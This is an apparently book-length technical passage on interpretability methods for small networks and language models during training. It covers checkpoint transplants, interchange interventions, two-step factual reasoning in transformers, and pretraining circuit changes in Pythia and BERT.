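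A probe's success can also show that an encoder is useful for a family of related tasks without showing which one the network performs. In another test, Chou and colleagues froze the encoders of their addition networks and trained linear probes to give a − b instead. Late in training, the probes did better on networks that had grokked addition than on the comparison networks.

The network with the shifted readout, which answers a + b + 1, is a simple example of a network on which interventions succeed even though its accuracy is low. Retraining the readout alone would correct its answers.

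A memorising network can seem to show the same pattern if the researcher scores swaps that produce pairs from the training set. For example, replacing the first operand of (3, 5) with 2 produces (2, 5), which the network may have memorised. If the network trained on 30% of the table, about 30% of such swaps produce a trained pair, and passing only those swaps is no evidence that the network learned a rule.

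Mehendale and Chopra's squaring perceptron showed both patterns that involve rank. It learned the rule while using nearly all its directions, and its rank fell later because its strongest directions grew.

The same perceptron kept reorganising after it became accurate. Mehendale and Chopra compared its 89 strongest hidden directions at each checkpoint with those at the end of training. At the checkpoint nearest the onset, the overlap was 0.84, on a scale where identical directions score 1 and random ones score 0.77. It reached 0.93 by step 20,000 and 0.98 by step 50,000, so most of the final arrangement developed while accuracy was at or close to 100%. The perceptron may have kept the same algorithm during this change, since the same computation can use different directions.

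Removing components gives more direct evidence of a changed circuit. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* measured the causal effect of attention heads at steps 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. At step 100,000, the important heads were mostly in the early and late layers, and bypassing a block of layers between them hardly changed accuracy. The four checkpoints are too far apart to show whether the bypassed layers became dispensable before or after the network generalised.

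### Moving one component between checkpoints

A researcher can test a diagnosis directly by building a network from parts of two checkpoints. If changes in the encoder caused the rise in accuracy between them, combining the later encoder with the earlier readout should improve on the earlier checkpoint's accuracy, but combining the earlier encoder with the later readout should not.

| Early encoder, late readout | Late encoder, early readout | What this suggests |
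|---|---|---|
| Low accuracy | High accuracy | The encoder changed |
| High accuracy | Low accuracy | The readout changed |
| High accuracy | High accuracy | Either change alone is enough |
| Low accuracy | Low accuracy | Both parts had to change, or their coordinates no longer match |

Mehendale and Chopra ran the first of these combinations on their perceptron. At step 10,000, the network got at least 99% of its training cases right but only 37% of held-out cases. With the readout from the end of training, the same checkpoint got 36% of held-out cases right. The later readout did not improve accuracy, so the early encoder probably limited it. The other combination, with the final encoder and the early readout, would show whether a better encoder was also sufficient to raise accuracy.

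A readout trained with the final encoder may not be the best one for the early encoder. Fitting a new probe at step 10,000 would show whether any linear readout could do better. The checkpoint had also begun to generalise, so the transplant doesn't isolate a network that has only memorised.

Parts taken from different checkpoints can also fail when combined because they use different coordinates. For example, if the encoder's representations rotate by 90 degrees between checkpoints and the readout rotates with them, the network's answers stay the same, but exchanging either part alone between the checkpoints ruins the answers.

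Mehendale and Chopra demonstrated this with perceptrons trained from different starting weights. One network's readout scored 1% on another's representations, the same as guessing, but 96% after a rotation fitted on the training inputs. The same procedure gave at most 1.4% with representations from an untrained network, a network trained on shuffled answers, or a network trained on multiplication, so the rotation did not create the answers. In the step-10,000 test, however, fitting a rotation lowered accuracy from 36% to 25%.

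A researcher can copy either a component's weights or its output from a late checkpoint into an early one. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) did both with an attention head in a language model. If copying the head's output produces the behaviour, that output is sufficient on the prompts tested. If copying its weights produces the behaviour, the early network can already supply the inputs the head needs. Copying the weights is therefore the better test of whether the missing change was inside the head.

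An experiment that moves several layers at once needs a control that moves other layers instead, to test whether the choice of layers matters. In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), researchers swapped attention patterns between two checkpoints of a language model. In one model, the layers they had identified as important scored 0.88 and 0.89 on a measure of how much behaviour transferred, while ten sets of other layers scored between −0.29 and 0.14. An earlier version of this control was faulty because six of its eight random sets overlapped with the important layers. The researchers also patched a checkpoint with its own patterns to check that the procedure itself does no damage, and the outputs stayed the same.

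How much a layer's weights change is a poor guide to how much the layer matters. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compared two versions of a 64-layer model for writing code and found that the weight changes were spread almost evenly across the layers. Exchanging only layers 24 to 31 produced about half of the difference in how often the models' programs ran out of time, while exchanging the first and last quarters of the network had little effect.

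*No Free Swap* (2026) reports that whether a layer looks redundant depends on how the researcher carries out the exchange. Averaging two layers' weights can fail even when exchanging the layers works, because the network may perform badly with intermediate weights.

Sometimes the relevant change isn't in any one component. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) combined the overall weight size from one grokking run with the relative values of the weights from another. The frequencies in the resulting network followed the run that supplied the relative values. The grokking delay weakly followed the run that supplied the size, and the researchers couldn't trace this effect to any single group of layers.

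A researcher can also continue training after the transplant. *Beyond Embedding Transfer* (2026) cites work in which networks grokked modular tasks sooner when they started with embeddings from a trained network. This shows that having a component makes the rest easier to learn, but not that the original delay occurred because the component formed late.

### Recording a run so that the order is visible

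Researchers should choose their thresholds before looking at the results, because the choice can reverse the order in which changes appear to happen. Mehendale and Chopra's transformers averaged 16% held-out accuracy 3,000 steps before reaching the 95% that counted as onset. By Chou and colleagues' 5% standard, onset would typically have come even earlier, before every change in the timeline. Saving the full curves lets others apply a different threshold.

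Mehendale and Chopra also tested their method of dating the fall in effective rank. They defined the method on 15 seeds, of which 14 generalised, and found that the fall came an average of 964 steps after the onset. On 15 new seeds, the lag was 850 steps. When they applied the method to artificial curves with known dates, it dated a gradual fall exactly but a sudden one 500 steps too early, so any bias would make the measured lag too short.

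Researchers need to align each run at its own onset before averaging the curves. Of the 29 transformers, 12 had generalised by step 10,000 and 17 had not. At that step, holding 99% of the middle layer's squared weight size took 43 directions in the transformers that had generalised and 77 in those that had not. The average across all 29 is about 63, which describes neither group. Averaging at fixed steps can also make several sharp changes at different times look like one gradual change.

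Negative controls should include networks that memorise without generalising. These networks have no onset of generalisation to align to, so they should be measured at the same training steps as the networks that generalise. Comparisons with networks that generalise without a delay can separately test whether a measure is specific to grokking.

The checkpoint files need checking too. *Checkpoint Reload Explains Most of the Measured State Gap* (2026) describes a comparison in which one set of results came from the last weights of a run and the other from the best weights, which the software had reloaded. Using the same checkpoint for both removed about 90% of the difference. *Lagged Coupling* found that some published checkpoints of the language model Pythia-2.8B had different labels but identical weights. Its remedy is to compute a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, for every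 checkpoint and confirm that no two match.

Finally, training has to continue well past the point where accuracy levels off, or researchers can miss changes such as the perceptron's late fall in rank. Accuracy can also change after it levels off. Mehendale and Chopra's perceptrons averaged 100% on multiplication at step 30,000 but 99.7% at the end of training. Researchers who want to restart training from a checkpoint should save the optimiser's running averages along with the weights. Mehendale and Chopra had to train for another 1,000 steps from their saved checkpoints to rebuild those averages before they could study what AdamW was doing.

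## Relations between entities: equality and two-step facts

A network that learns to add modulo 97 can usually apply the rule to the whole addition table. Networks can be less consistent with relations between people, places or objects. For example, a network can learn to combine two stored facts about people but fail to combine other facts it has stored just as well. Judging whether two objects are the same is simpler because it requires no stored facts about them.

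### Same or different

In the hierarchical equality task, the network receives two pairs of objects. The correct answer is True if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and False if they match in only one. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are True, and (A, B, C, C) is False. Psychologists use the same task to test relational reasoning.

Geiger and colleagues, who developed distributed alignment search, trained a three-layer ReLU network on this task. Each object was a random list of numbers. The network got every test case right, although the test objects never appeared in training. They then tested three rules, all of which give the right answers:

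1. Judge whether each pair matches, then compare the two results.
2. Judge whether the first pair matches, and leave the rest to the final step.
3. Keep the identity of the first object, and leave everything else to the final step.

In an example for the first rule, the base input is (A, A, B, C) and the source is (D, E, F, F). The answer to both is False. If a state holds the result for the first pair, copying it from the source changes "same" to "different". Both pairs in the base now count as different, so the network should answer True. The table gives the interchange accuracy for a network with 16 units per layer, using the largest alignment that Geiger and colleagues tried. Guessing would score 50%.

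| What the swapped states should hold | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Whether the first pair matches | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Identity of the first object | 52% | 53% | 51% |

The network aligns best with the first rule, and it has computed both results by the first layer. The second rule also scores well, but a network that evaluates both pairs necessarily evaluates the first one. The scores probably fall in later layers because the network has already combined the two results into an answer.

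These figures are the best of three searches, scored on the data used to fit them, so the controls matter. Geiger and colleagues looked for the first object's identity in the states that held the first pair's result, and the swaps succeeded only 50–51% of the time. These states therefore seem to hold the relation itself, unlike the word-entailment states described earlier. In small untrained networks, the search couldn't raise interchange accuracy above chance. In untrained networks with a hidden layer far wider than the 16-number input, it could, so a high score is weaker evidence in a very wide network.

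Restricting the search to rotations also matters. In their later paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that calculates the final answer directly from all four inputs. The circuit also works out whether the first pair matches, but never uses the result. Comparing that unused result with the final answer shows whether the second pair matches, so relabelling the variables this way makes the circuit look as if it followed the first rule.

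Geiger and colleagues also plotted task accuracy and interchange accuracy over training epochs, which appear to be the epochs of the alignment search. The search began after the network had finished training and did not change its weights, so task accuracy stayed constant. The curves therefore don't show whether the two measures rise together as a network learns the relation. To find out, a researcher would have to save checkpoints during the network's training and run a new search on each.

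### Combining two facts

To name the employer of Anna's spouse, a network has to find the spouse, Ben, and then Ben's employer. Ben is the bridge entity, which the question doesn't mention. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied how transformers learn to do this without writing down the intermediate step. They built an artificial world of 2,000 entities, each with 20 of 200 possible relations, which gives 40,000 facts. Every entity and relation was an arbitrary symbol.

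The network trained on all 40,000 facts individually. It also trained on two-step questions, which used only 38,000 of the facts. We can call these facts connected and the other 2,000 isolated. Ye and colleagues call the two groups in-distribution and out-of-distribution. The groups share the same entities, so Ben's employer could be a connected fact and his birthplace an isolated one.

The training set had 273,600 two-step questions, about 38% of the number that could be formed from the connected facts. The researchers tested an eight-layer transformer on 3,000 unseen questions of each type.

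| First fact | Second fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Connected | Connected | Learned in the second stage |
| Isolated | Connected | Learned in the third stage |
| Connected | Isolated | Not learned |
| Isolated | Isolated | Not learned |

In the first stage, the network memorised its training data. In the second, it began to answer unseen questions made of connected facts. The third stage took much longer to reach, and Ye and colleagues allowed up to three weeks of training for it.

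Two more experiments show what the second stage requires. When the researchers removed the individual facts and trained only on two-step questions, the network still learned to answer unseen ones, but later. In the other, they never put certain connected facts in the second position of a training question. The network failed on test questions that used those facts second, although it could still use them first. Facts that appeared more often in the second position also became usable there sooner.

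### Why the second position is harder

An earlier study, *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024), explains this difference. Wang and colleagues trained a similar transformer on the same kind of data. By about step 14,000, it had fitted its training data but answered at most 9% of unseen questions made of connected facts. It came close to 100% only after about 50 times as many steps. On questions made of isolated facts, it showed no progress even after two million steps. This is consistent with Ye and colleagues' result, because both facts in each of these questions were isolated, and Ye and colleagues' network failed on such questions too.

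Wang and colleagues used activation patching to trace the circuit, which works in two steps:

1. The lower layers look up the first fact and place the bridge entity in the middle of the network, at the position of the first relation.

2. The upper layers take the bridge entity and the second relation, and look up the second fact.

The upper layers can't access facts stored in the lower layers, so they need their own copy of any fact used in the second step. Training favors storing only the facts that appear in that step in the training examples. If Ben's birthplace never does, the network can still answer a direct question about it, but the upper layers have no copy to use for "the birthplace of Anna's spouse".

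Even with two copies of the facts, the two-step circuit is more compact than memorising. With 7.2 two-step training questions per connected fact, a network that memorises everything stores 40,000 facts and 273,600 answers, while the circuit needs at most 80,000 entries. Wang and colleagues suggest that weight decay favours the circuit for this reason, and they found that stronger weight decay made generalisation faster.

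Wang and colleagues also trained transformers to compare attributes, such as whether Anna is older than Carl. This doesn't require a second copy of the facts, because the lower layers look up both ages in parallel and the upper layers compare them. Isolated facts are stored in the same place as the others, so the network learned to compare them too. In a harder version, the researchers withheld some entities' values and gave the network only comparisons between those entities and others. The network got 99.3% of new comparisons between entities with withheld values right, where guessing would get a third, and it had inferred most of the missing values.

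### Finding the bridge entity

Ye and colleagues used a form of interchange intervention to test whether a state represents the bridge entity. Suppose Anna's spouse is Ben. One question asks for the employer of Anna's spouse, and another asks for the birthplace of Carl's boss. The researchers copy the state at "spouse" in the first question into the position of "boss" in the second. If this state represents Ben in a form the network can reuse, the answer to the second question should change to Ben's birthplace, which is the answer to neither original question.

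The swaps worked mainly in the middle layers, at the position of the first relation. During the first stage they almost never worked, even though the bridge entity was already easy to read from the same place. The table gives the share of cases in which the network's readout, applied directly to the state in layer 5, picked out the right entity.

| First fact | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
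| Connected | 92.1% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Isolated | 67.7% | 81.3% | 99.8% |

The first-stage scores are high because the entity is readable once the network has memorised the individual fact, even if the upper layers can't yet use it. A transformer of this kind processes a question from left to right, so its state at "spouse" is the same whether or not another relation follows. Training on the individual fact already requires it to produce "Ben" at that point.

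Ye and colleagues conclude that readability doesn't track reasoning. The connected facts support this, but for isolated facts the score rose from 81% to nearly 100% as the network learned to use them. Their second method supports the conclusion better. They inserted the state into another question and read the entity after the remaining layers had processed it. This worked for 98.6% of isolated facts in the second stage, before the network could use them in two-step questions.

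### Clustering

If the bridge entity is readable all along, something else about its representation has to change. Ye and colleagues measured how similar the network's states are when different facts lead to the same entity, as when Ben is both Anna's spouse and Dora's brother. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two states that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.

1. Collect the layer-5 states for all the connected facts that lead to an entity, and average them to get a centre.

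2. The cohesion score is the average similarity between these states and their centre.

3. The alignment score is the average similarity between that centre and the states for isolated facts that lead to the same entity.

In the first stage, the states for an entity were scattered. Cohesion then rose along with accuracy on questions made of connected facts. Alignment rose later, along with accuracy on questions that begin with an isolated fact.

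The two scores have different baselines. On average, 19 connected facts and one isolated fact lead to each entity. Nineteen states at right angles to one another would have a cohesion of 0.23, because each contributes to the centre, whereas an unrelated isolated state would have an alignment of 0. Both scores also use only states for the same entity. If every state in the network shared a large common component, both scores would rise without any separate cluster for Ben. Comparing the states with other entities' centres would rule this out.

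### Whether clustering causes generalisation

To answer correctly, a network must represent the bridge entity consistently and use it to look up the second fact. A network that learns to do both at the same time will show clustering and accuracy rising together, even if clustering alone isn't enough for a right answer. Clustering may still contribute to the rise in accuracy, because once the states for Ben look alike, upper layers that have learned to find Ben's employer after "Dora's brother" can also find it after "Anna's spouse".

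Ye and colleagues found that cohesion settled early in a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on the same data, while accuracy on unseen questions made of connected facts rose gradually. Clustering was therefore not enough to answer these questions, and the model still had to learn the second step. They also cite an experiment with three-step questions, but they say in the main text that cohesion settled before accuracy and in the appendix that the two rose together.

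They also claim that clustering is necessary, which is harder to support because one experiment changed the model and the other changed the task, but neither changed clustering directly. The best evidence comes from questions that begin with an isolated fact and end with a connected one. The network has already learned the second step for these questions, so it only has to represent the bridge entity in the usual form. Accuracy on them followed the alignment score closely, even through large fluctuations in the bigger model.

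In another experiment, Ye and colleagues varied the share of connected facts. Alignment and accuracy both rose when 80% of the facts were connected, but stayed low at 50% and 30%. This is consistent with clustering being necessary, but a smaller share of connected facts also meant fewer two-step training questions, which could have kept both low.

Generalisation probably doesn't require the states for an entity to have high cosine similarity. Cosine similarity depends on every direction in the state, including any that the upper layers ignore, so states for Ben could be scattered along those directions and still lead to the right employer. A direct test would add a training objective that keeps states for the same entity apart, and check whether the network can still generalise. An objective that draws them together, as Howe did for pairs with the same sum, would test whether early clustering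 speeds up learning.

Ye and colleagues call the success with isolated facts illusory. In their view, training on individual connected facts shapes the states that two-step questions also use, and the states for isolated facts then join the same clusters. When they removed the individual connected facts from training, the network never learned to answer two-step questions that begin with an isolated fact. This explains how the ability arises, but doesn't make it illusory. In the third stage, swaps also worked with bridge entities reached through isolated facts, so the network was using those entities to find its answers.

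### More questions and shared layers

Training a network on more two-step questions per fact can extend what it is able to combine. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a higher ratio of questions to facts made generalisation faster. At 18 questions per connected fact, accuracy on unseen questions reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting its training data. But each entity has only 20 relations, so this ratio covers about 95% of the questions that connected facts allow. Raising the ratio also didn't help with isolated facts, on which accuracy stayed at zero.

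In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) tried the same approach with facts from Wikipedia. Their dataset had only 0.5 two-step questions per fact, so they used a language model to generate more facts and questions. This raised the ratio to 8 for comparison and 6.25 for composition (chaining two facts). The table compares a GPT-2-style network trained on this larger set with an ordinary GPT-2 small.

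| Task | Ordinary network, isolated facts | Larger set, connected facts | Larger set, isolated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 59% | 100% | 96% |
| Composition | 3% | 93% | 7% |

The comparison questions asked, for example, whether two places are in the same country. Guessing yes or no would score about 50%, so the ordinary network did little better than chance. The extra data solved comparison but barely changed composition, as we would expect from Wang and colleagues' circuits. The accuracy of 95–100% in the paper's abstract therefore applies only to comparison. The figures also come from the best of three runs.

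Another approach is to share weights between layers, so that the upper layers can use the facts stored in the lower ones. When Wang and colleagues gave the last four layers the same weights as the first four, the network did learn to compose isolated facts, though much more slowly than connected ones. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, studied this process in another transformer with shared weights. The network fitted its training data by about step 100,000. Over the next 200,000 steps, the bridge entity became consistently readable for questions with isolated facts, but accuracy levelled off only after a million steps, so here too the network represented the bridge entity before it could make full use of it.

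He and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on 2,000 new facts. It could immediately use a new fact as the first step, but not as the second, even when it had found the right bridge entity. Sharing weights had made the original isolated facts usable in both positions, but new facts still required further training or more two-step examples before the network could use them as the second step.

He and colleagues also produced a network that seemed to have learned composition, but not in the usual way. They added training questions that used the isolated facts in the second position only. Accuracy on the test questions rose late, as in grokking, but the bridge entity was not readable in the middle layers. That alone is weak evidence that the network lacked the general procedure, because Ye and colleagues found a network that lost its readable code for the bridge entity while its accuracy continued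 to rise. The stronger evidence is that after fine-tuning, He and colleagues' network memorised the new facts but couldn't combine them with old ones.

### Stating the domain

A single accuracy figure can hide these gaps. Ye and colleagues' world allows about 800,000 two-step questions, of which about 5% have an isolated second fact. A network in the third stage could score about 95% on a random sample of these questions while failing nearly every one with an isolated second fact. The remaining errors all have the same cause, though a researcher might take them for noise.

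A claim that a network has learned a relation therefore needs a stated domain, the set of cases for which the claim holds. For the equality network, the domain includes new objects, as long as their numbers are generated the same way as in training. For Wang and colleagues' comparison network, it includes every stored fact.

The domain of composition has to be described by facts and their positions, because a list of entities isn't precise enough. If Anna is married to Ben, the network may be able to name her spouse's employer but not her spouse's birthplace, although both are facts about Ben. It may also be able to use Ben's birthplace as the first fact, to name the country he was born in, but not as the second. In the third stage, the domain is any stored fact followed by a fact that has appeared in the second position during training.

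To support a claim, interventions must be tested on the same range of cases that the claim covers. In the second stage, successful swaps with connected facts are no evidence about isolated facts, because the network does not yet represent the bridge entity the same way in both.

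## Evidence from language models during pretraining

Ye and colleagues chose every fact their networks saw, so they knew which questions were new. Researchers have much less control over a language model during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. They often can't tell whether a test case also appears in the training text. They may know a rule that gives the right answers, but the model may follow a different one that agrees with it on most sentences. They usually have only the checkpoints the developers saved. They can still collect all four kinds of evidence, though each tends to support a weaker claim than it does on a small table.

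### Familiar names and new names

One experiment in *Copying Before Suppression* shows how much overlap between training and test data can matter. The researchers trained small transformers on Wikipedia text and replaced a fixed share of it with examples of the naming task described earlier, where the model must complete "John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once. They then tested each model on names that appeared in those examples and on names that didn't. The model chooses between two names, so guessing would score 50%.

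| Share of task examples in training | Accuracy on familiar names | Accuracy on new names |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22% | 28% |
| 5% | 100% | 90% |
| 15% | 100% | 91% |
| 30% | 100% | 76% |

The last three models would score the same on a test that used only familiar names. The new names are new to the task but may occur elsewhere in the Wikipedia text. A researcher testing an ordinary pretrained model can make up new sentences, but the training text may still contain close variants of them.

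### From copying a name to suppressing it

The models that saw no task examples scored well below 50%, so they favoured the repeated name. The researchers found the same preference early in the training of Pythia, a family of language models with 154 public checkpoints each. In the Pythia model with 160 million parameters, accuracy fell to 32% at step 2,000 and later rose close to 100%. Its loss on a sample of ordinary text fell steadily over the same period, so the drop in accuracy was not visible in the overall loss. However, this accuracy only compares two names. At step 2,000, on 99% of prompts, the model's top choice for the next word was neither name.

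The researchers then overwrote the model's state at the second mention of the repeated name. This raised the right name's average lead over the wrong one from −0.75 to +0.20 at step 2,000, but lowered it from +3.79 to −0.33 at the end of training. Random values of the same overall size had almost the same effect, so the change came from losing the original state, not from what replaced it.

Part of the recovery came from a single attention head that lowers the score of the repeated name. Copying its final weights into the step-2,000 model closed 35% of the gap to the finished model's lead. The same procedure closed 68% and 41% of the gap in two larger Pythia models. Copying eight other heads instead closed at most 11%. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 raised accuracy only to 36%, so the early head was not just a weaker version of the final one.

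The public checkpoints are too far apart to show the order of events. The share of the head's attention on the second mention rose from less than 1% at step 2,000 to 85% at step 3,000, with no checkpoint in between. The researchers therefore trained another model of the same design and saved it every 50 steps around this period. Its accuracy was lowest at step 2,850, so its checkpoints can show the order of events in that run, but not when they happened in the public one.

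### Numbers greater than 23

Another task in the same study is closer to arithmetic. Given "The war lasted from the year 1723 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 23. The model's score is the total probability it gives to two-digit numbers above 23 minus the total for 23 and below, so it ranges from −1 to 1. Accuracy is the share of prompts with a positive score. In several early layers, the researchers replaced the state at "23" with the state from a prompt with a different starting year.

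| Pythia model | Accuracy at step 1,000 | Change in score at step 1,000 | Change in score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 32.0% | +0.08 | −0.74 |
| 410 million | 55.3% | +0.10 | −0.67 |
| 1 billion | 26.7% | +0.32 | −0.73 |

The original state made the models' answers worse at step 1,000, but by the end of training, good answers depended on it. The model with 410 million parameters went through this reversal without a phase of below-chance accuracy, since its accuracy was already above 50% at step 1,000.

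That 50% isn't a firm baseline, though. A model that ignored the starting year and spread its probability evenly from 00 to 99 would be right for every starting year ending in 48 or less and wrong for every later one, so its accuracy would depend on which starting years the researcher chose.

Copying could explain the early result. A model that tends to repeat "23" scores badly because the answer must be above 23. If its state came from a prompt about 1761, it would tend to repeat "61", which counts as correct because it is above 23. Copying would also fit the early preference for repeated names, but the researchers tested for it only in the naming task.

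The result from late in pretraining rules out a model that always favours high numbers such as 95 instead of following the rule "choose a later year". Such a model would be accurate on most prompts, but replacing its state at the starting year would hardly affect its score. The result doesn't rule out a model that favours years slightly later than the start, perhaps because most wars are short. A proper interchange test would also check the new answer. For example, the model should favour numbers above 61 after the state for 1723 is replaced with the one for 1761.

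Not every task shows such a reversal. In another test, models had to choose the right verb form after phrases like "the keys near the cabinet". Replacing the state at "cabinet" changed the score by +0.020 at step 256 and +0.022 at the end of training. So neither longer training nor the method automatically produces a reversal.

### Two heads, three heads, two heads

He, Wu and colleagues also followed one language model through training, the GPT-2-style model that appears as seed 21 in their comparison of circuits. Using the same head swaps as before, they looked for the smallest set of heads that, when swapped, changed the model's answer more than 95% of the time. From step 200,000 on, the model's accuracy on the naming task stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%.

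| Training step | Success rate of the best pair of heads | Heads needed to exceed 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 95.8% | 2 |
| 250,000 | 93.7% | 3 |
| 300,000 | 94.4% | 3 |
| 350,000 | 94.0% | 3 |
| 400,000 | 96.3% | 2 |

In the last column, the circuit seems to gain a head and then lose it. He, Wu and colleagues present this as an example of training crossing a threshold. That description fits better than the one in the earlier table of patterns, where a circuit that changes while accuracy stays flat may mean that one solution is replacing another. The best pair's success rate varied by only 2.6 percentage points, and with a threshold of 93%, the model would have needed two heads at all five checkpoints.

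Part of the variation may also come from the choice of prompts. The success rates were measured on 2,048 prompt pairs, and another sample of that size would typically give rates about half a percentage point higher or lower. The value at step 300,000 is only 0.6 points below the threshold, so a different sample could have put it above. The fall from 95.8% to 93.7% is probably too large to be due to chance in sampling.

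The search could also have missed a sufficient pair at the earlier checkpoints, because it covered only 14 heads, which the researchers had selected in the finished model. To show that the mechanism changed, they would need evidence that doesn't depend on the threshold, such as a head that takes on a different role. If the same pair carried the answer at every checkpoint with slightly varying success, there would be little reason to call the mechanism new.

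*Copying Before Suppression* also provides stronger evidence of a change much earlier in the same training run. At step 1,500, replacing an early layer's output with its value from a prompt without the repetition raised the right name's lead by 1.12. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered it by 4.08. The head that later suppresses the repeated name had almost no effect at step 1,500, but replacing it in the finished model cut the lead from 3.41 to 1.48. Although a change of sign is also a threshold crossing, with the threshold at zero, both effects changed by a large amount.

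### Suppressing a structure during training

Researchers have also intervened in the training of language models. In an early example, *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained versions of BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words. Some attention heads in such models specialise in grammatical links, such as the one between a verb and its object. The researchers call this syntactic attention structure.

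In ordinary training, the structure appeared abruptly at around step 20,000. The model's grammar then improved sharply. The researchers measured grammar with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which the model should score the acceptable sentence higher. They dated each change by the point where the measure's slope increased most, so the dates do not depend on a chosen level of performance.

To test whether the structure matters, they added a term to the loss:

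new loss = ordinary loss + λ · Σ γ(x, y).

The sum runs over pairs of grammatically linked words x and y, and γ is the largest attention weight between them. A positive λ penalizes attention to linked words, which suppresses the structure, while a negative λ promotes it. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which the researchers trained each model further.

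| Syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for complex grammar. The drop from 0.74 to 0.67 is evidence that it contributes, but 0.67 is still well above the 0.50 expected from guessing, and they accept that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some abilities. The penalty may also do more than remove grammatical structure. A hidden word's grammatical neighbours are often the best clues to what it is, so discouraging attention to them also deprives the model of useful information that isn't grammatical. Penalizing attention to equally close words with no grammatical link would help separate the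 two effects.

Promoting the structure didn't improve grammar either. The BLiMP score stayed the same, and the other two measures got much worse. The strength of the structure also didn't correlate with the models' abilities across ordinary runs with different random seeds, so a researcher who measured syntactic attention in finished models would have learned little about which was better at grammar.

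The effect of suppression depended on when it ended. Under suppression, the model switched to another strategy at around step 6,000. If the researchers removed the penalty well before then, the usual structure still appeared, sometimes earlier than normal. If they removed it after the other strategy was established, the usual structure never rose suddenly. Removing the penalty in the middle of the switch gave the worst models. Brief suppression slightly lowered the loss, but the advantage was no longer significant after longer training.

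The study also tracked the intrinsic dimension of the activations, a measure of how complex the model's representations are. The dimension fell for most of training but rose between the appearance of syntactic attention and the improvement in grammar. A fall in dimension would therefore have been a poor sign that the model was learning grammar.

### Compressing 47 relation decoders

Compression can also be used to study what a finished language model represents. Suppose a model's middle layers represent "Paris" by a list of numbers s. For the relation between a capital and its country, a matrix W and an offset b can often turn s into something close to the model's representation of "France":

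decoder(s) = Ws + b.

The model's final layer then converts the result into a word. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) asked how much such decoders have in common. For the language model GPT-J, each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, so the matrices for 47 relations contain about 788 million numbers.

The researchers replaced the 47 separate matrices with one compact network that produces them all. Narrow matrices reduce the model's representations of the subject, relation and answer to shorter lists of numbers, and a small shared block of numbers combines them. The relation's list determines how the block's parts are mixed. If the lists for the subject, relation and answer have 50, 30 and 50 entries, the network needs 4,096 × 130 + 50 × 30 × 50, or about 607,000 numbers. Networks with fewer than a million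 numbers decoded the relations more accurately than the separate matrices, which were estimated from eight examples each and averaged 41% accuracy.

The researchers trained the compact network directly on correct answers, rather than making a smaller copy of something that already existed, so it could have memorised some of those answers. For subjects kept out of training, it did at least as well as always giving the relation's most common answer in 34 of the 47 relations. On an extended set of 79 relations, it averaged 42% on such subjects, compared with 30% for the most common answer. It had learned something that extends to new subjects, but much less than its size alone might suggest.

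Producing a decoder for a relation that was left out of training is harder. On the extended set, this worked only when the new relation was so close to a trained one that their decoders were practically interchangeable. Results were much better for arithmetic relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 3", with an average accuracy of 96% on relations left out of training. Unlike facts about fruit, companies and cities, these relations vary in a regular way, so a network can infer a missing one from those around it.

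Christ and colleagues applied each decoder to the subjects of every other relation to find out what the decoders extract. The decoders for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic were interchangeable, with accuracies of around 65%. The occupation decoder was more accurate on characteristics than the decoder made for them. Decoders for the colours of a fruit's inside and outside were also interchangeable, with accuracies of about 30%. The researchers conclude that a decoder extracts a coarse property, such as gender, colour or country, rather than the particular relation. The same groups of decoders were interchangeable in two other language models.

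The gender result is weaker than it seems if there are only two possible answers, because always giving the more common one would score at least 50%. Even so, a decoder's accuracy on its own relation can be misleading when another relation has the same answers for most of the test examples. For example, "the colour of this fruit" and "the colour of the inside of this fruit" have the same answer for an apricot but not for a watermelon, so a decoder tested mostly on fruits like apricots could score well with either relation.

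Shared properties don't fully explain the compression. Most of the original 47 relations have little in common, and few of their decoders work on one another's subjects, yet the compact network used fewer numbers than separately compressed matrices of similar accuracy. Christ and colleagues take this as a sign of further shared structure, which they have not identified.

### A baseline for familiar and unseen strings

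As in the incremental code described earlier, a string of symbols takes fewer bits if the model assigns it a higher probability. If strings from the training data take fewer bits than equally grammatical unseen ones, the model has learned something about those particular strings. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) uses an artificial language to calculate how many bits a model should need if it has learned the grammar perfectly without memorizing any particular string.

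The language has 60 symbols in six categories of ten, called A, B, C, D, E and U. Each string contains one symbol from each of the first five categories, in order, with a U symbol at the start or the end. This allows 2 × 10⁶ strings.

1. A model that knows nothing gives all 60 symbols equal probability at each of the six positions. A string then takes 6 log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits.

2. A model that knows only the grammar gives all two million strings equal probability, so each takes log₂(2 × 10⁶) = 20.93 bits.

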